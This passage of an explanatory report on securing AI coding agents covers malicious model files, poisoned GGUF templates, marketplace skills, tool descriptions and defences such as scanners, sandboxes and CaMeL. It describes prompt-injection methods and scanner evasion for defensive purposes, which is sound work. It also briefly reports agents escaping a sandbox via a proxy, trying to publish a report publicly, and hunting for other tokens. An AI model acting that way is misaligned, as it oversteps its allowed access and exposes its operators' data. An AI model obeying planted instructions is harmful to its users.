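Model files in some formats can run code when a program loads them. The best-known example is Python's pickle format, which is common among older model files. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to hold only arrays of numbers and descriptive data, so loading a safetensors file should not run any code. A company deploying agents can require safetensors for every model it runs and convert models in other formats inside a sandbox.

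Checking the format of the weights isn't enough, because other files in the folder can contain or load code. On 24 November, the security firm JFrog found Hugging Face repositories whose configuration files pointed to malicious Python code. If the user had allowed the loader to trust code from the repository, the malicious code ran before any weights loaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of the models contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The company should keep that loader option off. If a model can't run without it, someone has to review the repository's code as they would any other program.

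A weight file can also carry text that steers the model. GGUF, a common format for running models locally, includes a chat template, which is a small script that formats each prompt. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. Two hid a Windows trojan, and three had templates meant to make coding agents with shell access download and run a script. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total.

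*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. It found only five malicious models, but it could detect only the kinds of tampering it was able to recognise. The company should extract the template from any GGUF file and review it as part of the prompt. Düzgün also offers a tool that rebuilds a clean file from a suspect one. The rebuilt file has a new digest, so the publisher's signature no longer applies and the company has to record and sign the new digest itself.

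Configuration files in code repositories present a similar problem. SafeDep lists seven tools whose configuration can contain a shell command: the editors VS Code and Cursor, the agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler.

| Event | What may then run a command |
|---|---|
| Someone opens the folder | Editor settings |
| An agent session starts | Agent settings |
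| Someone installs dependencies or runs tests | Package manager settings |

Opening a folder or starting a session usually triggers a one-time prompt asking whether to trust the project, and many developers accept it without reading. An unattended agent has nobody to read the prompt, so its operator has to decide in advance. Miasma used all seven kinds of file to start the same malware. Scanning the project's dependencies would not have found these files, because they were part of the project itself.

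For the coding agent, the launcher should replace such files in the working copy of the repository with the approved versions. The harness should read its settings only from the release, never from the project it is working on. If the agent proposes a change to one of these files, both the platform team and the usual developer review it.

### Waiting periods

None of the checks so far can prove that a file is harmless, but a waiting period gives other people time to discover whether it is harmful. Its usefulness depends on how long harmful files stay available before somebody discovers them, which several cases from 2026 help to estimate.

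| Case | Time available | With a one-day wait | With a one-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-made PyPI package | About 1 hour | Avoided | Avoided |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Avoided, if the wait starts with the altered file | Avoided, on the same condition |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Under 18 hours | Avoided | Avoided |
| Two GGUF models with a hidden trojan | 3 and 5 days until the public report | Dormant files admitted | Avoided |

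The proxy should start the waiting period when it first sees a particular digest. Many tools instead measure a version's age from its official publication date. The attacker replaced cached copies of the Cursor extension, so a tool that looked up the genuine version's date could have judged the tampered file older than it was. If the genuine version had been published two days earlier, for example, the tampered file could have passed a one-day wait immediately. According to Cursor, the exposure lasted from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time.

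The proxy also has to repeat its check at the end of the wait. If it had fetched the tampered extension at noon, held it for a day and released it without checking again, it would have served the malware long after Cursor had removed it.

The GGUF models show how dormant malware could get past a waiting period. According to Faisal, their publisher uploaded them on 22 and 24 November and activated the trojan with an update on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that earlier downloads contain the trojan but not the trigger. With a one-day wait, the company would have admitted the dormant files. It might also have admitted the update, depending on whether the wait ended before Düzgün's report appeared the next day. If the wait had applied only to new repositories and not to each new version, the company would have admitted the update immediately.

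A one-week wait would have kept out both models, since Hugging Face had disabled them by the time Faisal wrote on 28 November. But a copy of one of the other malicious models was still available through Ollama, a separate service for running models locally. If a proxy had downloaded that copy, checking Ollama again would not have revealed the problem. The proxy should therefore also check security advisories, which may cover copies on several services.

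These cases can't show what share of attacks a wait would stop, because they include only attacks that somebody found. How long undetected malicious packages stay available is unknown. Popular targets also attract more scrutiny. HiddenLayer came across the fake Privacy Filter among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, but a malicious update to an obscure library may go unnoticed for months. There is a good case for waiting at least a day and a reasonable one for waiting a week, but no evidence that either wait makes a file safe.

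Waiting would be less effective if everyone did it, because there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, but it would still give registries and researchers time to check files. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package made in the test, and Düzgün found the GGUF models by scanning. Neither method depends on customers installing the file first.

#### Urgent fixes

Waiting also delays security fixes. PHP, a programming language used on many websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, as SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A one-week wait would have delayed the fixes until 28 October, at least two days after those attacks, while a one-day wait would have ended on 22 October.

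A single waiting period for everything is therefore a poor choice. The example company could adopt these rules:

| Kind of pull | Wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New library, new model or ordinary update | 7 days | Owner, or automatic for a familiar library |
| Fix for a published flaw that affects the company | 1 day | Owner |
| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using or are likely to use within days | None | Owner and security team together |

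An attacker could announce an urgent fix to get a harmful version approved under the last row. The two people should therefore confirm the flaw through the project's own advisory and a second source, and approve one digest rather than the whole package. They waive only the waiting period, so the signature check, scans and trial installation still apply, and these can take minutes. If the company can't confirm the fix quickly, it can switch off the affected feature or block access to it in the meantime.

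Even this procedure depends on somebody announcing the flaw, but regular updates partly protect against flaws that nobody has announced. The fix for Plugin4Shell in Claude Code came out in June without a notice, and AIR made the flaw public in September. Under the table's rules, the company would have treated the June version as an ordinary update and installed it after seven days. A company that updated its agents only when an advisory appeared would still have been exposed on the day AIR published the flaw.

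### Promotion and the release manifest

The approved files have to reach production unchanged and in the combination the team tested. A release manifest records that combination. It contains the record the company froze before testing, plus the project packages, tool descriptions, network addresses and a version to roll back to.

The manifest for release 41 of the coding agent could look like this. The versions and digests are invented, and the digests are shortened.

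| Item | Version | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Provider's release name and date | None available |
| Model settings | 6 | 4be1…90c2 |
| System prompt | 23 | a07c…5d1e |
| Harness | 3.8.1 | 19f3…c840 |
| Harness settings and approval rules | 17 | e2d5…7b06 |
| Sandbox image, with shell and package installer | 30 November | 6c98…12af |
| List of project packages, with a digest for each | 112 | d411…8e37 |
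| Issue-tracker MCP server | 1.9.4 | 70ba…f659 |
| Tool names and descriptions | 9 | 3e0d…a4c1 |
| Testing skill, instructions and script | 5 | b826…09d7 |
| Privacy Filter, every file in the folder | First approved version | 58c7…e31b |
| Start-up files for editors, agents and package managers | 31 | f19a…46d8 |
| Token permissions | 8 | 0d62…bb95 |
| Approved network addresses | 14 | 93e4…27fc |
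| Test report | 2 December | c5a0…681d |
| Rollback version | Release 40 | 27d9…e50a |

The manifest should list the tokens' permissions but not the tokens themselves, because anyone who can read the manifest could use any tokens in it. The digest for release 40 is the digest of that release's own manifest, which identifies all the files in the release.

The monthly run of fixed tests is a weak substitute for a digest of the main model. A supplier-hosted MCP server would leave a similar gap, although the company could still record the server's tool descriptions and stop the agent if they changed.

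The platform team signs the manifest with a key that the agent can't reach, and the launcher holds only the public key to verify it. This addresses a fault in the coverage matrix, where whoever changed the skill could also change its recorded digest. An attacker would now need both write access to the skill and control of the signing key.

#### Automatic updates

Automatic updates have to be off for everything on the list, including the harness, plugins and editor extensions. Otherwise the agent in production can differ from the tested one within hours. Because this also stops fixes from installing automatically, a scheduled job should check for new versions each day and open a request for each one, which then follows the same route as any other pull. If nobody is responsible for that job, switching off updates will leave the company with old software and known flaws.

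Packages that the agent installs during a task need the same treatment. The manifest lists every version the agent may install, not just those the project uses today, and the installer refuses anything else. When the agent asks for an unlisted library, the request goes to the proxy, and the library can appear in a later release.

#### The check at load time

The launcher must compute each digest from the files it is about to load. Plugin4Shell worked because the agents treated a successful request for the right version as proof that they had received it. After the check, the launcher should make the files read-only, or a process in the sandbox could change them before the agent reads them.

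Computing the digest of a ten-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second adds only ten seconds to each start. A long-running agent should restart at set intervals so that the launcher repeats the check.

When the check fails, the launcher should refuse to start the agent and keep the unexpected file for the security team. It should not download a fresh copy and continue, because that would destroy any evidence of tampering, even though it would restore service after a damaged download.

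#### A small first rollout

The company then gives release 41 a small share of the work. Suppose it receives 200 issues a day and sends 5% of them, or ten, to the new release. If a fault appears in one issue out of twenty, the chance of seeing it at least once on the first day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. After three days and 30 issues, it is 79%. A one-day trial of this size would miss such a fault more often than not, so the company should run the trial longer or send more issues to the new release.

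The team decides beforehand what will halt the rollout, such as a blocked connection that release 40 never attempted, a forbidden action, or a clear drop in solved issues. It compares the two releases over the same days because the issues change from week to week. A rollout limits how many sandboxes a harmful file can reach, but it is unlikely to reveal malware that stays inactive until a set date or a later update.

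#### The rollback version

The company keeps release 40 in its own store, with every file in the release's manifest, because a registry may remove those files. The team should practise switching back to release 40 before it needs to, and confirm that the release still works with the current issue tracker and database.

Rolling back to an earlier release also restores any flaws that later releases fixed. If release 41 contained an urgent fix, the team may need to apply it to release 40 and test the result before using it. If the team is rolling back because of a malicious file, it first has to search the earlier manifests for the file's digest, because the file may have been dormant in several releases before anyone noticed it.

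## Checking skills and tool descriptions

A digest can confirm that a skill is the one the company approved, but somebody still has to judge whether it should have been approved. Scanners do much of this work for ordinary software, but they are less effective on skills and tool descriptions, where the dangerous part may be a sentence in plain English.

Suppose the example company's developers want to add a public skill that drafts release notes. The support team also wants to switch from its own copy of the issue-tracker MCP server to the one the tracker's supplier hosts.

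### Harm without harmful code

A code scanner looks for code that is harmful in any context, such as known malware, but an instruction to an agent may be harmful only in some contexts. For example, "Include the settings file in your summary" is reasonable in a skill that diagnoses faults for staff but dangerous in one that writes public replies. A list of forbidden phrases can't be used to distinguish these cases because the wording is the same.

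Many skills also contain no code files to scan. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, and only about 10% of them included code files.

*The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) reports that ClawHub's audits catch known malware and suspicious domains. They can miss a skill that adds an affiliate link to every recommendation to earn its publisher a commission. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such a skill on ClawHub, which installed no malware but gave users biased financial advice.

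### Tools that change after approval

An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, so a description can carry a prompt injection. Koc and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that used malicious descriptions and attacks that used descriptions that changed later.

If the company runs its own copy of the server, the tools change only when the company installs a new version. If the server is hosted, the supplier or anyone who breaks into it can change the tools at any time. The company then has no file to pin, and its review covers only the list of tools it received on the day of the review.

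The release manifest already records the approved tools' names and descriptions, and it should also record their inputs. The harness can then withhold any tool that differs from the record until the support team has reviewed it. This check doesn't detect a change in the program behind an unchanged description. For example, a tool for adding comments could start sending copies elsewhere while its description stays the same. If the support team can't accept that risk, it should keep its own copy of the server.

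A marketplace listing does little to show that an MCP server is safe. Badlani and Bansal (2026) report in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* that the security firm OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

### Malicious skills in 2026

#### The ClawHub campaign

In early February, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and led users to install software that stole their passwords. A few days later, the Chinese security company Antiy gave a much higher figure in its own report, also called *ClawHavoc*.

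| Malicious skills | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | 1 February | Koi's audit of the 2,857 skills then listed |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones, by Antiy's count |
| 824 | 16 February | Koi's updated total, after ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills |

These figures are consistent because Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Koi's total more than doubled in two weeks, but as a share of the marketplace it fell from 12% to about 8%.

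The figures don't show how many victims there were. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads in total, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malware.

#### Flawed and malicious skills

A flawed skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a carelessly stored password, while a malicious skill was written to do harm. Flawed skills are much more common, though headlines often conflate the two. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed 31,132 skills and found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one critical security issue in 13.4%, VentureBeat reports, but Snyk's staff confirmed only 76 as malicious.

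Researchers also differ in what they accept as confirmation. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted only skills that a person checked, and Snyk's staff didn't have time to check every skill the scanner flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) required harmful behaviour. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers examined every skill their detector flagged. Koc and colleagues used ClawHub's verdicts, which come from a language model.

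| Survey | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

The three larger surveys suggest that a few skills in every thousand are malicious. The true share could be higher, because detectors miss some malicious skills and marketplaces have already removed others. The share also varies widely by marketplace and date, as ClawHub's 12% in February shows.

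Some skills don't fit either category. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and found 82 that hid harmful behaviour behind a legitimate purpose. It also found tools for security testers. These are offensive by design, so whether they count as malicious depends on who uses them.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, and the number it considered only suspicious grew from about 10,000 to over 25,000.

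#### Clones that turned malicious

In July, an attacker copied the project behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a look-alike account. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the skills were clean when skills.sh first recorded installs on 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to run credential-stealing software. Zenity noticed about three weeks later, on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of its report.

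The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. A one-week waiting period would have kept out both packages but not the skills. Pinning the skills to the clean version would have protected a company that approved them before 11 July.

The install counters for the cloned skills totaled more than 1.7 million, but Zenity says it doesn't know how many people the attack harmed. Someone who installed several of the skills was counted several times, some installs came before 11 July, and an agent could have a skill installed without ever reaching the harmful part. Zenity advises treating a computer as compromised if the malicious software ran on it, and treating any other installation as an exposure to investigate.

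According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills.

### Six checks before approval

The company can put the release-notes skill through six checks, starting with the cheapest. Each one catches something that the others tend to miss.

#### Publisher and history

As with packages and models, the reviewer starts from the project's own website, which would have exposed the Paperclip clone. The reviewer then checks the publisher's account. At the time of the campaign, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish, and a single account uploaded 677 of the 1,184 packages that Antiy counted. An account that publishes hundreds of skills within days is easy to spot, and blocking it removes them all.

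A long history is weaker evidence of safety, because a project can change hands or its account can be stolen. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could.

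#### Comparison with the approved version

When a new version arrives, software compares it with the approved copy and shows the reviewer the changes. People read ten changed lines more carefully than a 500-line document. The comparison has to cover every file, because the harmful command in the Paperclip clones wasn't in the main instruction files.

The first version of a skill has no earlier approved copy to compare it with, but if the skill came from a marketplace, the company can compare it with the version in the original project. This comparison will not reveal a problem if the original was malicious from the start.

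It also can't cover material outside the skill's folder. Badlani and Bansal describe a harmless fake skill that a security firm built in June 2026. It passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners and reportedly reached about 26,000 agents, because the scanners never rechecked an outside link whose contents could change. The example company should refuse any skill that fetches instructions or code from outside, or copy the material into the folder before the review.

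#### Static scan

A static scan reads the files without running them. It takes little compute and is good at recognising known malware. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub. VirusTotal, which combines about seventy antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 14 of those, but it flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills with a suspicious verdict. The model that gave the verdicts had the scanners' results as input, so these figures show what each scanner responds to but don't measure its accuracy.

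*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harsher test of accuracy, running three public scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |

The scanners checked only the main instruction file of each skill, and the researchers had switched off SkillSpector's language model. The full products may do better, but in this reduced form they give very little protection.

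Scanner makers report much better results. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which evaluates SkillFortify on its own benchmark, reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills. It also quotes Snyk as reporting that its scanner caught 90–100% of malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 harmless ones. Part of the gap may come from the choice of test skills. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text filter that wrongly flagged 9% of harmless skills from collections used in its training, but 62% from other collections. A company should therefore test a scanner on the kind of skills it uses before relying on the maker's figures.

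Attackers can also design skills to pass scans. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that its malicious test skills got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build. Unit 42 also found five malicious skills from real attackers that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, although ClawHub had added two scanners after the February campaign. VentureBeat reports that three major scanners all fail to inspect some kinds of file in a skill. The company should treat any file that a scanner skipped as having failed the scan.

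Scanner makers don't dispute that their tools have limits. VPN Central's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh* reports that OpenClaw calls its VirusTotal scans one layer of security, not a complete defense. Vercel says its audits show users a risk level before installation. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, argue against letting any single scanner decide, and they describe SkillSpector's findings as advice. A Cisco tool scans skills before installation and then watches the installed files for changes. These positions are reasonable, but a user who sees "Pass" on a marketplace page may take it for a guarantee. Unit 42 found a "Pass" verdict on a skill that delivered credential-stealing software.

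#### Review by a language model

A language model can judge whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose, which a static scan can't. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that the strongest models caught nearly all the malicious skills in a benchmark of 5,520 cases, though false alarm rates varied between models. The benchmark was introduced in the same paper, so the result needs to be repeated on skills from other sources.

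False alarms were a serious problem in the survey by Holzbauer and colleagues. GPT-5.3 flagged 27% of the skills it reviewed on skills.sh. The researchers then gave the model part of the surrounding project for 2,887 cases that both it and Cisco's scanner had rated as risky, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This extra review cost about one cent per case.

This method clears false alarms with little effort, but it probably clears some malicious skills too. Two researchers checked the results by hand for only 18 repositories and judged them all harmless. The method also relies heavily on whether a skill matches its project, and a skill in a complete clone, like Paperclip's, matches very well.

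A prompt injection in the skill could also fool the reviewing model. The company should therefore give that model no tools and let it flag a skill but never clear one that another check has flagged.

#### Trial run with false credentials

Some harm appears only when an agent uses the skill. In a trial run, the company installs the skill in an isolated copy of its agent, plants false passwords and keys, and logs every command, file change and connection. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) enables only the skill under test, sets up the files and accounts it needs, and supplies fake versions of any outside services it uses, such as a mailbox. Zenity's trial runs recorded the Paperclip clones collecting credentials.

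The false credentials should go where real ones would be. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) put them in environment variables, configuration files and the inputs that a skill's documentation asks for. Of 3,156 skills picked out by static analysis, 1,427 showed at least one suspicious sign when they ran. The researchers then classified those skills by hand, because such signs can have an innocent explanation.

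*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) both warn against treating a trial run without visible harm as evidence that a skill is safe. The trial may lack the date or file that triggers the harmful part, or the agent may refuse to carry it out. If the agent refuses a harmful instruction, the skill still fails the check, because another model might have obeyed.

Researchers often want firmer proof than a company needs. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls a skill malicious only if the log shows concrete harm. This is a fair standard for accusing a publisher, but a company deciding whether to install a skill can reject it on suspicion, because it can usually find or write another.

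#### Human review of permissions

Finally, a reviewer writes down what the skill needs for its stated job and compares this with what it requests or used in the trial. The release-notes skill has to read the project's history and write one file, so it needs no network connection or credentials. If it requests the repository token, the reviewer should refuse it, whatever the scanners found. Unit 42 similarly recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with its documentation.

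This check catches skills that request more permissions than they need, including those that are carelessly designed rather than malicious. It misses harm that a skill can do with reasonable permissions, such as the biased financial advice on ClawHub. To catch that, a reviewer would have had to read the instructions and ask who benefited from them.

Koi argues that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. This is probably true for marketplaces, but the example company adds only a few skills a year, so someone can read each one in full.

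### What a 95% scanner leaves behind

A marketplace has to rely mostly on software to check skills. In a hypothetical example, a scanner checks 10,000 skills, 300 of them malicious. It catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Harmless | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 479 | 9,521 | 10,000 |

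The scanner misses 15 malicious skills, and about 40% of its alarms are false. If only 30 of the 10,000 skills were malicious, which is closer to what the larger surveys found, the same scanner would raise about 199 false alarms and 28 or 29 true ones. *MalSkills* reports this effect in practice. Its detector was less precise on real marketplaces, where 220 of 620 alarms were false, than on a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills.

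A second check could re-examine the 479 flagged skills to clear the false alarms. Suppose it clears 90% of the harmless skills but also 5% of the malicious ones. False alarms would fall from 194 to 19, but the number of malicious skills that get through would rise from 15 to 29.

Or the second check could search the 9,521 skills that passed.

| Second check | Missed skills it finds | New false alarms |
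|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%, with errors unrelated to the first scanner's | 14 of 15 | 190 |
| Has the same rates but the same blind spots | None | Up to 190 |
| Catches 60% of what the first scanner missed and wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 of 15 | 10 |

At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer needs 51 hours to check the alarms from the first option and about five hours to check those from the third. The third option finds fewer malicious skills, but it may be the only one the marketplace has enough reviewer time to use.

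The second check's overall catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds. A check that caught only 5% of all malicious skills would leave none undetected if those were the 15 that the scanner missed. Another scanner with a 95% catch rate might add nothing, because it could miss the same 15.

When scanners disagree, they may be finding different attacks or raising different false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. Without knowing which skills were malicious, we can't tell whether the scanners complement each other.

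To find out, a marketplace can run the first scanner on a set of known malicious skills and try the second check on those it misses. With a 5% miss rate, even 300 skills would yield only about 15 misses. The set also needs variety. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they reflected a few large campaigns, so a scanner could score well by recognising the same attack hundreds of times. After a static scan, a trial run is a more promising second check than another static scan, because it can reveal behaviour that isn't visible in the files.

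## Limiting what the agent can do while it runs

Some malicious skills and packages will pass every check before production. Even an agent built entirely from sound parts may follow a stranger's instructions or do more than its task requires. Runtime controls address both problems by limiting each tool call and what it can reach.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the bug in issue 4127 and needs to push the fix to the code host for a developer to review.

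1. The model proposes the call. Its request names the tool, the repository, the branch and the changed files. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The harness checks the request against the policy, a set of rules that the agent can't edit. If the policy refuses the call, it ends here.
3. A credential broker, a small service outside the sandbox, issues a token for this call. The token covers one repository and expires after five minutes. The broker attaches it after the request leaves the sandbox, so neither the model nor a malicious package can read it.
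4. The sandbox runs the command, with access to the working copy of the code but not to other files or machines.
5. The firewall checks the destination and lets the connection through, because the code host is on the approved list.
6. The harness passes the code host's answer to the model, with a label that gives its source and marks it as untrusted.

The label doesn't stop the model from obeying the text. It becomes useful when a later rule depends on it.

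### A small policy

In the coverage matrix, the harness removed write access once the agent had read a public issue. Every task starts with a public issue, so applying that rule strictly would stop all work. The company therefore allows a few narrow kinds of write operations and blocks the rest.

| Call | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read, edit or run files | Inside the sandbox | Allow |
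| Install a package | The release manifest lists the exact version | Allow |
| Push a branch and propose a change | Company's repository, new branch for the current issue, no change to release settings | Allow |
| Reply to an issue | Current issue only, no text from a private file | Allow |
| Delete or reset data outside the sandbox | None | Ask a person |
| Anything else | None | Refuse |

The push for issue 4127 goes to the company's repository on a new branch and changes two files that handle dates. It meets every condition in its row, so the harness allows it.

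Suppose issue 4128 contains a planted instruction, and the agent tries to reply with text from a private configuration file. The agent is allowed to use this tool and answer this issue, the token would be valid, and the firewall would allow the connection. The call fails only the condition on private text. The harness recorded the file's text when the agent read it, so it finds the same text in the reply and refuses the call.

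With the last row, the company doesn't need to foresee every harmful call. Some evidence supports rules of this kind. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which checks each call and its arguments against a policy.

### What sandboxes, address lists and credentials miss

A container keeps a group of processes apart from the rest of the machine, but it shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an escaping program would usually also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Neither kind of isolation limits what the agent does with the services it is allowed to contact, which is how OpenAI's test agents got out through a package proxy. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. According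 to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation.

The policy's first row also has a weakness, because the harness checks the text of a shell command, and a command that appears to run the tests may start a script that does something else. *AgentBouncer* (2026) moves this check to system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection. This cut the success rate of 340 test attacks on coding agents from 99.4% to 10.6%. A defence must also let legitimate calls through. Another defence in the comparison interfered with so many of them that the agent solved only 1.2% of its ordinary tasks.

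Address lists are coarse because one address can serve many customers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy for the company's own coding agent, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. But the example company's private repository and a stranger's public one may be on the same code host, and the firewall can't distinguish them. The policy's condition on the repository distinguishes them for calls that go through the harness. For other traffic, the gateway has to reject any credential that the broker didn't issue.

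An agent can send data to the wrong place even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic reviewer refused the second attempt.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token works. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) list existing standards that can add other limits by recording who delegated a task, restricting a token to one service, or tying it to one sender so that a thief can't reuse it. They criticize the protocols through which agents work together for leaving these protections optional. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders want each agent to have its own identity with permissions for its task, which would also make it possible to tell from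 the logs which agent acted.

A hijacked agent can still do harm during the five minutes a token lasts. Short lifetimes also help little if the agent can find older credentials. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The sandbox should therefore contain no long-lived credentials.

### CaMeL and the tracking of data

The policy's check on private text catches copies but would miss a paraphrase or a translation. A more thorough method tracks each value from where it entered the system, even if the wording changes. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which does this by dividing the agent between two models.

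Suppose a support manager asks an agent to summarise today's public issues and mail the summary to the support team. The planning model sees only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the issues, passes them to a quarantined model to summarise, and mails the summary. The quarantined model has no tools. An instruction planted in an issue can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

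An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may see it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are small Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. These policies are needed because dividing the work between two models does not prevent every data leak. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the unchanged plan sends it. If the notes are labeled, a policy can block the reply.

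Labels can also miss leaks, because they may track data but not the plan's decisions. If a plan posts "yes" or "no" depending on a value in a private file, neither word comes from the file, but readers learn something about the value.

#### Results and costs

Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against CaMeL if the policies are right, because CaMeL does not rely on recognising hostile text.

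In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each configuration.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
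| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent treated some text as untrusted data and passed it to another agent, which took it as an instruction. CaMeL's guarantee for each agent therefore doesn't extend to the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version called multi-CaMeL that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

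These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so the fact that none succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5 is little evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. The team also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results show how well it protects the plan but not how well it prevents leaks.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, regenerating it after errors and calling the quarantined model for each untrusted result.

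The larger obstacle for the coding agent is that this design can't handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. Fixing a bug is often such a task, because the next step depends on the issue, the code and the last test results. The same paper describes a more flexible variant that writes the plan one line at a time. The example company could sensibly use CaMeL for summarising and routing issues, and rely on the sandbox and the policy for repairs.

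### Harmless calls that add up to harm

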